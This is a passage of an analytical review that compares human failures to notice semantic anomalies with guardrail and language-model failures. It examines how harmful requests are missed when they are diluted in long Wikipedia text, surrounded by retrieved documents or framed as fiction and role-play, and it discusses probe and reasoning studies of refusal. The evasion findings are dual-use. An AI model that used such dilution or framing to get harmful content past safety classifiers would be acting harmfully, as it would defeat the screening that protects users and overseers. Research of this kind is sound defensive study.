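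A shift in criterion may also explain part of the drop in hits. When Llama 3 judged hate speech one sentence at a time, it caught 89% of the harmful sentences, but its overall rates imply that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of −0.7, which means it was strongly biased toward flagging. Given a list, it flagged roughly as many sentences as were harmful, though often the wrong ones. For example, if a tenth of the sentences in a list were harmful, and a model flagged a tenth of the list and caught half the harmful sentences, it would flag only 5.6% of the harmless ones. Its d′ would be about 1.6 and its criterion 0.8. Hits would have fallen from 89% to 50% even though the model had become better at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones.

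The 50% hit rate is invented, but the real results make something like this plausible. When 5% to 10% of the sentences were harmful, Llama 3's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was slightly higher when it judged sentences in lists than when it judged them one at a time. This held for both hate speech and offensive language. When a quarter or more of the sentences were harmful, judging them one at a time gave better results.

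These results don't show how coherence affects detection, because the sentences were unrelated. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that random lists may make the task easier, since a model doesn't have to follow harmful content through a continuous story. The task also required models to match sentences to numbers over a long list, so in some misses a model may have recognized the harmful sentence but given the wrong number.

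### Dilution without the extra length

Adding harmless text makes a document longer and the harmful share of it smaller. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these effects by testing 15 guardrails, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. They placed harmful and harmless samples in Wikipedia text of up to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same length with copies of the harmful sample, so the text grew without reducing the harmful share.

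As the text grew from 256 words to the maximum, the average hit rate fell from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% with copies. Length alone therefore lowered the hit rate somewhat, and dilution lowered it considerably more. Chu and colleagues found something similar in chat models. Repeating a harmful passage hardly changed how often most models translated it. But when the length was fixed at about 1,000 tokens, four of six models produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points less often when all of the text was harmful than when a tenth of it was.

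Chen and colleagues also tested harmless samples, so d′ and c can be calculated. The table compares the shortest and longest texts for four guardrails that almost always gave a usable answer.

| Guardrail | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% → 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% → 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |
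| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% → 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% → 32.4% | 10.6% → 5.4% | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 |

All four guardrails became less sensitive, and their thresholds for labeling text "unsafe" rose. If Llama Guard 3's threshold had changed but its sensitivity had not, it would still have caught about 39% of the harmful samples at its new false-alarm rate. It caught 14.5%, so much of the failure came from lost sensitivity. These estimates could be distorted if scores for harmful and harmless samples have unequal spreads, but a fall in sensitivity (d′) of 0.8 or more is too large to dismiss for that reason.

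The mechanism appears to be diluted attention. Chen and colleagues examined six guardrails and measured how much attention went to the harmful sample from the position where the model gives its verdict. That share fell by a factor of three to five as the Wikipedia text grew, but it did not fall when copies were used instead of Wikipedia text.

Surrounding harmful text with harmless text weakens some guardrails more than others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of harmful samples at the greatest length, down from 84%. Chu and colleagues surrounded each of their 94 hate passages with three news articles and asked models to translate the whole text. When Llama Guard 3 screened the inputs, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful translations rose from 0% to 75.5%. With OpenAI's moderation classifier, it rose only to 5.3%. Chu and colleagues had used that classifier to select the passages, which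 gave it an advantage, but this doesn't explain why the news articles affected it so little.

The studies differ on where harmful text is easiest to detect. Llama 3 detected harmful sentences best near the beginning of Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists and worst near the end, whereas the guardrails in Chen and colleagues' tests generally did better with harmful text at either end than in the middle. The easiest position probably depends on the model and on where its instructions are placed.

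### Harmless documents beside a harmful request

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to a user's question before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A guardrail may then receive the question and the documents together. A study by She and colleagues tested whether adding the documents changes the guardrail's judgment. They gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections, first alone and then with the five English Wikipedia passages that best matched each request. The guardrails were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrails, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

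The documents changed the label for 10.9% of requests on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every request was harmful, so each change either created a miss or corrected one. On average, 72% of a guardrail's changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The documents must therefore have created misses on about 9.1% of requests and corrected them on about 1.8%, which means about 83% of all changes created misses. This is higher than the 72% average across guardrails, so the guardrails that changed their labels most often must also have tended to make a larger share of their changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

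She and her colleagues also tested guardrails that judge a chatbot's reply instead of the user's request. The documents changed 8.4% of these guardrails' labels. The researchers checked 200 of these changes by hand and judged 63.5% to be for the worse.

This design tests coherence the most directly of the three. The harmful request is identical in both conditions, and the guardrail has no competing task such as translation. The researchers can replace the matching documents with the same number of random ones from the same collection, which changes how well the surrounding text fits the request while keeping its length roughly constant. The documents come from an automatic search, so they are not evidence of the user's intentions and give the guardrail no good reason to judge the request more leniently. It is therefore hard to defend the new misses as a sensible response to context, in the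 way one might defend translating a court ruling.

Even one document changed many labels, and further documents added little. When GPT-oss-20B judged replies, 12.4% of labels changed with one document and 15.5% with eight. She and colleagues conclude that the number of documents matters much less than their presence. But a 20-word request would make up only 11% of the text with one 170-word document, and 2% with five. The first document causes by far the largest drop in share, so dilution could explain why it has the largest effect. The near-plateau after that is harder to explain by dilution, because Chen and colleagues' guardrails kept getting worse as the harmful share fell below 1%.

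Chen and colleagues also found larger effects than She and colleagues did at similar lengths. Llama Guard 3's hit rate fell from 66% to 38% when the text grew from about 250 to 1,000 words, whereas adding five documents in She and colleagues' experiment changed at most 24% of any guardrail's labels. One likely reason is that She and colleagues put the request at the end, labeled "Question", so the guardrail didn't have to find it.

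### Fewer misses or fewer objections?

The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests from two collections of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The documents changed about 14% of the guardrails' labels, and this time only 33% of a guardrail's changes were for the worse, on average. Most changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", which was correct for these requests, so false alarms fell.

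She and colleagues call this a benign-context bias, meaning that harmless text shifts judgments towards "safe" whether or not the request is safe. They suggest that a guardrail may associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer input makes it uncertain. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two causes.

To see why false alarms matter, suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that with documents, its hit rate falls by 7.3 points, as in the study, and its false-alarm rate falls by 6 points.

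| Input | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Request with documents | 0.827 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 0.07 |

The miss rate has risen from 10% to 17.3%, but almost all of the change is in the criterion, and d′ has hardly moved. Someone who tested only harmful requests and assumed that the false alarm rate had stayed at 20% would calculate a d′ of 1.78 and overestimate the guardrail's loss of sensitivity more than threefold.

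The study's rates fit this example fairly well. If documents change 14% of labels on safe requests, and two-thirds of those changes are corrections, false alarms fall by about 5 points. With a starting hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ would fall to 1.98. However, the result depends on the starting false-alarm rate, which may be higher because these safe requests were meant to provoke false alarms. For a guardrail that wrongly flagged half of them, d′ would go from 1.28 to 1.07 with the same 5-point fall in false alarms. Individual guardrails can also differ from the average. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on harmful requests and the most stable on safe ones.

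Adding a few harmless documents probably makes guardrails less likely to flag anything and, to a lesser extent, worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The much longer texts in Chen and colleagues' tests clearly had both effects. If only the first effect is present, lowering the flagging threshold for inputs that contain documents would recover the missed requests, but the false-alarm rate would return to its old level. Lowering the threshold can't restore a guardrail's lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

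The guardrail comparison shows the same trade-off. The two GPT-oss models missed the fewest harmful requests but had the highest false-alarm rates on safe ones.

### Does a fitting context hide harm?

If language models miss harmful requests for the same reason that people miss "Moses", relevant documents should hide a request better than random ones. The evidence is mixed. She et al. tested five guardrails on both replies and requests. On replies, relevant documents changed more labels than random ones for four guardrails, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. On requests, relevant documents changed more labels for three guardrails but fewer for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. She et al. suggest that relevant text distracts a guardrail from what it should judge, while unrelated text is easier to ignore.

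Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they compared random Wikipedia passages with passages on a topic similar to the harmful sample. Guardrails caught more of the harmful samples among related passages, by about 2 to 4 percentage points depending on length, and 14 of the 15 guardrails showed this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is priming, in which text on a risky topic keeps the idea of risk active, so the guardrail responds more strongly to the harmful part. In Kamas and colleagues' study, a preceding question about Moses and the sea helped people in a similar way.

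A related document can therefore make harmful material less conspicuous, but it can also cue the model to danger. These opposite effects may partly cancel out, which could explain the small differences in both studies. Counting label changes in both directions together, as She and colleagues do, also makes it harder to see which effect is stronger.

Chen and colleagues' other comparison gives more support to the idea that harm is easier to detect where it looks out of place. They put the same samples into real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia text, and measured the average hit rate of six guardrails.

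| Surrounding text | Hits at 256 words | Hits at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 49.0% |

Guardrails missed harmful requests much more often in conversations, where such requests look much more ordinary, than in code. The gap in miss rates was 15 percentage points in the shortest texts and 22 in the longest. A combined measure that also penalises false alarms was higher for code (67.9, against 47.0 for conversations), so the guardrails were not simply flagging more of everything that contained code. The result resembles the gap between the bicycle accident and the air crash in Barton and Sanford's experiment.

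The difficulty has other possible explanations. Conversations, unlike code, contain requests from other users, so a guardrail has several requests to choose from and may judge a harmless one instead of the harmful one. If so, the same difficulty would arise with scrambled conversations, and coherence would not be the cause.

Even the related passages in these experiments were separate extracts rather than parts of one document. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) comes closer by using complete legal contracts, in which detectors often missed planted instructions that they had flagged when shown them alone. But a contract also surrounds the instruction with much more text, so this drop in detection doesn't isolate the effect of coherence either. Isolating it would require the scrambled control, which places the same harmful passage at the same position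 in an intact document and in a shuffled copy. Both versions would also be tested with a harmless passage to measure false alarms.

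## Whether missed anomalies still register inside readers and models

When harmless documents lead a guardrail to change its label from "unsafe" to "safe", the new label doesn't show whether the guardrail failed to represent the harm or represented it but gave it too little weight. An answer of "two" to the Moses question is just as ambiguous. Psychologists have therefore looked for traces of missed anomalies in people's eye movements and brain activity, and computer scientists have looked in language models' probabilities and internal states.

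### Eye movements

Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, tracked people's eyes as they read short passages with hard-to-spot errors. In one passage, described in Bohan's thesis, hijackers force a plane to land and the authorities "negotiated with the scared and desperate hostages". Authorities negotiate with hijackers, so "hostages" is wrong. In the correct version, they "communicated with" the hostages. Because "hostages" appears in both versions, the word's length or rarity can't explain any difference in how people read it.

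The 28 participants read for comprehension, answered a question after each passage and knocked if they had noticed something wrong. They noticed 49.7% of the anomalies. Afterwards they all passed a test of the relevant knowledge, such as whom the authorities negotiate with. The table compares anomalies they noticed, anomalies they missed and passages without anomalies.

| Measure | Noticed | Missed | Sound |
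|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word at first reading | 343 ms | 314 ms | 328 ms |
| Total time on the critical word | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
| Looked back from the words just after it | 42% | 27% | 21% |
| Returned to the words just before it | 63% | 40% | 46% |

Participants who noticed an anomaly had usually read past it before slowing down and going back. In *Shallow semantic processing of text*, Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) found the same delay with phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants". Readers who later reported the error had spent no longer on the phrase at first, but had spent longer rereading it.

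When participants missed an anomaly, they read the passage much as they read a passage without one. Their reading showed no reliable sign of the disruption that occurred when they noticed an anomaly, and Bohan and Sanford concluded that missed anomalies had not registered at all.

The experiment could have detected a disruption as large as the one for noticed anomalies, but might not have detected a much smaller one. Participants looked back 6 percentage points more often after a missed anomaly than in a sound passage, and 21 points more often after a noticed one. The standard error of the first difference was 4.2 points, so its true value could be anywhere from about −3 to 15 points.

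A later experiment in Bohan's thesis did find weak signs that readers register anomalies they miss. Participants looked at a missed anomaly more often than at the same word in a passage where it made sense, and they read the words after it more slowly. Bohan thought these effects too weak to rely on without a replication.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection* (Cook, Walsh and colleagues, 2016). Participants read statements and judged them true or false. Only weak impostors that participants detected caused immediate difficulty, but both strong and weak impostors caused difficulty later in reading, whether or not participants detected them.

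Cook and colleagues explain this with the RI-Val theory. As *Validation of illustrated texts* describes it, a reader's mind automatically activates related knowledge, links it to the text and then checks the links by simple pattern matching. The check comes last and starts without a decision, so it could slow a reader who never becomes aware of an error.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Someone judging whether a statement is true needs to compare it with what they know, whereas someone reading about a hijacking mainly needs to follow the story. The slow misses in van Oostendorp and de Mul's experiment also came from true-or-false judgments. But a reader who only half remembers a fact may also hesitate before accepting a false statement, so slow reading doesn't prove that an error registered.

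When Bohan didn't warn participants about anomalies, their eye movements showed much less disruption. Some of the rereading in the other experiments may therefore come from the task of finding and explaining errors. If so, the absence of rereading after a miss is weaker evidence that the anomaly didn't register.

### Brain recordings

Researchers can measure the brain's response to a single word by averaging recordings from scalp electrodes over many trials. One part of that response, the N400, is a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. It is larger for words that are hard to fit into their context, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks". Its size varies by degree, and *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* reports a smaller N400 for unexpected but plausible words than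 for anomalous ones.

The late positivity, also called the P600, is a positive shift that starts about half a second after the word. Researchers first linked it to grammatical errors, but some errors of meaning produce it too. Kuperberg and colleagues (2003) found a strong late positivity and no N400 effect for "eat" in "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat". Eating fits a breakfast scene, but eggs can't eat. Psychologists disagree about whether the late positivity reflects reanalysis of the sentence, a conflict between grammar and plausibility, or a more general response to the task.

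Bohan recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read passages one word at a time. They noticed 73% of the hard anomalies, such as the government, rather than the union, rejecting a pay offer, and 98% of the easy ones, such as someone washing a floor with a bucket of mud. The table shows the average voltage along the middle of the scalp, in microvolts.

| Time after the word | Sound | Hard, noticed | Hard, missed | Easy |
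|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–500 ms | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 500–900 ms | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

Easy anomalies produced an N400 effect (the lower voltage in the first row), followed by a late positivity. Hard anomalies produced only the late positivity when participants noticed them, and no late positivity when participants missed them.

In *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (2011), Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, including Bohan, likewise reported no N400 effect for hard anomalies and no sign that people had unconsciously detected the ones they missed. They concluded that readers who miss such an anomaly don't use the information that would reveal it.

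The lack of an N400 effect only weakly supports that conclusion. Hard anomalies produced no N400 effect even when people noticed them, so a missed anomaly could have registered just as fully without producing one. The late positivity is a better test because it separates noticed from missed anomalies. But participants in Bohan's experiment pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error, so the late positivity may partly reflect deciding to report it. The effect also varied between experiments in *Going the Extra Mile*, where anomalous words produced a larger late positivity than expected words in one experiment but not in another.

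In *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with spoken German. Hard anomalies that listeners noticed did produce an N400 effect, compared with both sound sentences and missed anomalies. German is therefore a fairer test of whether missed anomalies register, and they did not produce the full response. A further experiment in English again showed no N400 effect, so the difference seems to lie in how the two languages are processed.

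One result in Bohan's table does hint that readers registered anomalies they missed. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the voltage was lower for missed anomalies than for passages without anomalies (3.2 against 4.8), although the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was also strongest further forward on the scalp than a typical N400, and it disappeared when Bohan's laboratory repeated the experiment with spoken passages. Bohan suggests that it may have arisen by chance or reflected participants' low confidence in their answers, which an experiment on detecting changes in pictures had linked to a similar shift.

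### What lowered confidence adds

Beucler and colleagues also found that people had low confidence when they missed a wrong word. They infer that many people who answer "two" must activate "Noah" at some level, though not necessarily consciously.

A person can report slight doubt on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas Bohan and Sanford's participants had to knock and then explain the error. Participants who felt only vague unease probably stayed silent, and their trials would have been counted as misses. Including those trials should have made traces of missed anomalies easier to find, so the lack of reliable traces is evidence against widespread doubt in that experiment.

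Lowered confidence may also reflect a poor match to memory, even if readers don't register an error. In the partial-matching account, Moses fits the story slightly less well than Noah. If confidence depends on that fit, people should be less sure of "two" when the question says "Moses". But Goliath fits even less well and should lower confidence further, and Beucler and colleagues found no clear difference between strong and weak impostors.

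### The apple Megan never ate

A language model's surprisal at each word gives researchers something like a reading time. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used surprisal to study coherence illusions, in which a story seems coherent only because an earlier detail resembles a later one. They tested ten models on short Dutch stories that psychologists had written for experiments with people.

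In one story, Megan finds a bowl of fruit. The story says which fruit she ate and which she did not, then continues, "Next morning, Megan again ate an apple". The word "again" makes sense only if Megan has already eaten an apple. Takmaz and colleagues compared four versions. The table shows the average surprisal of "an apple", or its equivalent in the other stories, for two of the models, GEITje (about 7 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million).

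| What Megan did the day before | Does "again" make sense? | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green apple | Yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green pear | Yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green apple | No | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green pear | No | 17.4 | 13.3 |

In the third version, which produces the illusion, the story mentions an apple but Megan hasn't eaten one. That mention, which psychologists call a distractor, cut GEITje's surprisal by 8.9 bits compared with the fourth version. Each bit of reduction doubles the probability, so GEITje treated the apple as roughly 460 times as probable as in the fourth version. All ten models ranked the four versions in the same order.

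Repetition alone could explain why the third version is so much less surprising, so this drop doesn't show that the models treated the story as coherent. Language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, an effect called contextual entrainment. In the fourth version, "apple" hasn't appeared.

Comparing the second and third versions largely removes this problem, because both mention one apple and one pear and differ only in which fruit Megan ate. The incoherent version had 3.9 bits more surprisal under GEITje and 0.9 bits more under GPT-Neo. Both models' predictions therefore reflected something about who ate what, GEITje's much more than GPT-Neo's.

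In a second set of stories, a manager eats one fruit and an assistant eats the other. The corresponding gaps were 3.6 bits for GEITje and 0.1 bits for GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo, the smaller model, evidently responded to whether the story had mentioned an apple, and hardly at all to who had eaten it.

### Do people read the stories the same way?

People had already read these stories in eye-tracking experiments by Kloostra and colleagues (2026). When the story was incoherent, a matching distractor made them read the critical words faster and, in one experiment, rate the story as more acceptable.

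Takmaz and colleagues found that a model's surprisal predicted how long people looked at "an apple eaten", the words that follow "again" in Dutch. In the first set of stories, when GEITje's surprisal was one standard deviation higher, people spent about 1.5% more time on their first look at these words and 7% more in total.

The match is less close than this suggests. Stories in which "again" makes sense are easier for both people and models, so any measure that separates the four versions will predict reading times to some extent. When Takmaz and colleagues included story version in the analysis, GEITje's surprisal no longer predicted any of the three reading measures for those words in the first set of stories, while GPT-Neo's still predicted two. GEITje, the larger model, was better at telling coherent stories from incoherent ones, but GPT-Neo's surprisal better predicted the differences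 in human reading that the versions didn't already explain.

### Removing attention heads

A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms side by side, called heads. Takmaz and colleagues looked for the heads behind the illusion in a medium-sized Dutch version of GPT-2. For each head, they measured how widely it spread its attention over the earlier words when the model reached "again". The measure is called attention entropy:

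entropy = −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to word j. Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one word and highest when every word gets an equal share. Takmaz and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their entropy differed between the two incoherent versions, only one of which mentions an apple. They then blocked the information that the top 25 heads passed on and measured surprisal again.

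Removing the heads changed surprisal in three versions of the story, but not in the one that never mentions an apple. It had a similar effect on the stories about the manager and the assistant. In a third set of stories, which used "too" in place of "again", it affected surprisal in all four versions. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the same heads track both real and illusory links in a story.

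That would fit partial matching well, since one process would produce both the correct retrieval and the error. But heads that just copy words from earlier in the prompt would give the same result. In the first set of stories, removing the heads changed the results for every version except the one with no earlier "apple" to copy. Takmaz and colleagues also don't report what happens when they remove 25 random heads, so some of the change may come from general damage to the model.

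They also trained a probe to identify which of the four versions the GPT-2 model had read. Its best accuracy on held-out stories was 71.88%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its errors confused the two coherent versions with the illusion. The test set had only about 30 stories, a fifth of the 36 sets, and the accuracy is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 40 rounds of training. A probe can also separate some of the versions by detecting whether "apple" appeared earlier. Its success shows that the model carried information about the differences between the stories, but that information need not have included whether a story was incoherent.

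### Harm signals in early layers

Rahman (2026), in *Truth Lies Deep*, makes the stronger claim that a model's early layers detect the harm in a request, but that this signal is lost as later layers interpret the request as part of a harmless story.

Rahman trained two probes on each of three small models, Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2b. One probe read an early layer, about 15% of the way through the model, and the other read the last layer. Rahman trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of safe and openly harmful prompts, then tested them on 100 harmful requests set in fiction, role-play or programming tasks, without the obvious words from the training data. The early probes flagged 58% to 65% of these requests. The late probe flagged 18% for Phi-3 and 22% for Gemma. For Qwen, the early probe did 50% better than the late one, which implies that the late probe flagged about 40%.

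The late detection rates therefore vary more than the paper's abstract suggests, since it puts them all below 20%. The paper is also inconsistent about where the signal disappears. It puts the critical depth at 15% to 20% of a model's layers, but in Phi-3 the signal collapsed between layers 10 and 12, roughly a third of the way through.

A bigger problem is that all 100 test prompts were harmful. Rahman reports no false-alarm rate for harmless stories, role-play or programming tasks, so the early probe might have flagged many of those too. If it caught 60% of the disguised requests and wrongly flagged half of the matching harmless ones, its sensitivity (d′) would be only about 0.25. If the late probe caught 18% and wrongly flagged 2%, its sensitivity would be about 1.1. The late layer would then carry the better signal, even though its probe caught less than a third as many disguised requests.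 These false-alarm rates are invented, but the results don't rule them out.

The information may also have survived in the model's late internal states even though the late probe failed to detect it. The probe learned to separate open requests from safe ones, and stories may shift the late states to the "safe" side of that boundary. A probe trained on disguised requests and matching harmless stories might still separate them. Rahman says no linear classifier could distinguish the late states from those of safe prompts, but tested only classifiers trained on open requests.

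Early layers also tend to reflect individual words more than the meaning of a whole text. A probe of these layers may therefore respond to both a crime novel and a request for instructions if they share a dangerous topic. Other words can reveal that topic even without the most obvious trigger words. Finally, Rahman gives no figures for how often the models complied with the 100 requests, so the experiment can't show that a model recognised the harm in a prompt and then answered it anyway.

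If Rahman is right about the order of events, models differ from people. Readers usually show no difficulty with a well-fitting anomaly at first and slow down only later, whereas Rahman's signal is strongest in the early layers and then fades. The comparison is loose because every layer processes the whole prompt, so early layers aren't the same as early moments of reading.

### Recognising harm without refusing

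The steering experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* are better evidence on this question because they changed the models' internal states rather than only reading them. The harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, so a model can represent a request as harmful without the signal that produces a refusal. But the researchers created this separation by intervening, so the experiments don't show how often it occurs when a model translates a harmful document.

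Laubrock's probes on human and AI chat messages showed a similar separation without any steering. The task did not involve harm, but the result shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the information.

In a transformer, the state at each position doesn't depend on later positions, so adding harmless text after a harmful passage leaves the states at the passage's own positions unchanged. If a model flags the passage alone but misses it when harmless text follows, the loss must occur after the passage is encoded, when the model brings the information together to answer. The diluted attention that Chen and colleagues measured in guardrails fits this explanation.

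Even then, "registered" may be too strong a word, because the model may represent the passage's topic and details at the passage's own positions but judge it harmful only at later positions, where the added text can interfere. The argument also doesn't apply when the harmless text comes first, as in She and colleagues' tests, because that text could then change how the model represents the request itself.

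For people, eye movements and brain recordings suggest that most missed anomalies in ordinary reading never register as errors. Cook and colleagues' delayed reading and Beucler and colleagues' confidence ratings suggest weak registration, at least when the task is to judge a statement or answer a question. For models, the surprisal results show partial registration of incoherence, while dilution looks more like information that a model holds but doesn't use. It is still unclear whether a model represents the harm in a coherent document that it translates. To test this, researchers would need to train probes on harmful and harmless passages in matching documents and apply them to the same prompts that the model answered. They could then strengthen the harm signal in the documents the model translated and see whether it begins to object.

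## What makes language models check more carefully

People miss more wrong words when they have to do a second task at the same time. If models behave similarly, a second task should make them rely more on what is plausible and less on the text itself. Emura and Sugawara tested this by having models do arithmetic while reading (*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, 2026).

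### Arithmetic while reading

Some of the sentences described a plausible event, such as a bartender blending a cocktail. Others described an implausible one, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. The model then answered a yes-or-no question about who did what. For an implausible sentence, it could answer correctly only by sticking to what the sentence said. Emura and Sugawara compared three conditions:

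- single, in which the model read the sentence and answered the question
- noisy, in which pieces of addition problems appeared between the words and the model had to ignore them
- dual, in which the model read the same mixture, solved the sums and then answered the question

The noisy condition measures how much the jumbled text alone hurts performance. For four of six sentence types, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences in the dual condition than in either of the others. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern, although they answered nearly every question correctly. Errors were most common with 30-digit sums and with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which seems sensible to a reader who ignores the small words.

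The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) generally lost accuracy in the noisy condition but lost no more in the dual condition. Emura and Sugawara could not explain why the models differed, and even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell into different groups. Perhaps the jumbled text was already hard enough to make these four fall back on plausibility, so the sums had little further effect.

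When the correct answer was "yes", the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences in all seven models. A model could show this pattern just by becoming more likely to answer "no" to absurd questions. Only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also showed the wider gap when the correct answer was "no", where the error is to say that the plausible event happened.

Emura and Sugawara ran a small version with people, using only one-digit sums. They recruited 33 participants and analysed the 14 who met the same accuracy standards as the models.

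| Sentence | Single | Noisy | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

As predicted, the gap grew, from 2.5 percentage points in the single condition to 3.5 in the noisy condition and 6.4 in the dual condition, but the group was too small for statistical tests. Accuracy on plausible sentences also fell by 13 points, so most of the decline was a general loss of accuracy.

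Giving a model sums to solve is only roughly comparable to loading a person's attention. A person doing sums has less attention left for the sentence, but a transformer puts every word through the same layers whether or not it has sums to solve. The sums may instead impair the model's checking by putting more text between the sentence and the answer. A control in which the model copies out digits before answering would test this.

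### Reasoning before the answer

Researchers can often switch a model's written reasoning on or off. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared six models with and without reasoning on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. The models received each claim in five forms, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with evidence. The table shows how often the models disputed false claims and agreed with true ones.

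| Model | False claims disputed, without → with reasoning | True claims accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

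Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points. In Qwen 3 8B, much of the change came from objecting more often, since the model also accepted fewer true claims. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims. However, reasoning also made the models give fewer neutral answers, which counted as wrong whether the claim was true or false, so part of their gain may come from taking a side more often.

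Even with reasoning, the models failed to dispute 26% to 42% of false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. The second range is harder to interpret because a model may treat the demand as a request for persuasive writing.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The reasoning included expressions of uncertainty in 57% of cases. In most of those, the model then made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim and built on them. The uncertainty resembles the lower confidence of people who miss "Moses", but it is hard to tell whether the false claims caused it without knowing how often it also appears when claims are true.

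More reasoning did little for guardrails that judge a request alongside retrieved documents. She and colleagues ran their main tests with the two GPT-oss models at low reasoning effort, then repeated them at high effort. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they reported results only for GPT-oss-120B. Adding documents changed that model's label less often at high effort than at low effort, by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies.

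GPT-oss-120B was already the most stable guardrail for requests, with documents changing only about 3% of its labels. High reasoning effort lowered that figure by 0.5 points compared with low effort, or roughly a sixth, and a smaller share of the changes were for the worse. But the guardrail still missed more harmful requests with documents than without them, and She and colleagues judged the extra computation impractical for routine screening. The test compared high effort with low effort, so it doesn't show what the first few sentences of reasoning contribute.

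*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that greater reasoning effort made models refuse harmful requests in long contexts more often. The extra reasoning increased the cost and did not stop every unsafe response.

### A verdict before the reasoning

Reasoning might help so little because the response is largely determined before the model starts to write. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in four open reasoning models with 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether the model would eventually refuse.

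The probe ranked a random refused request above a random answered one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state. This information became readable mainly near the end of the prompt.

Some requests are easy to judge at once, so an early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off at various points and generated several endings from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, different endings seldom led to different decisions. When the reasoning switched between arguments for refusal and arguments for compliance, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the decision.

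Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where decisions changed, each model improved on either harmful requests or harmless ones, but not both. This looks like a shift in criterion, meaning how readily the models refuse.

People also often keep their first answer, but in Beucler and colleagues' experiments, extra time helped them with distorted questions without making them worse on undistorted ones.

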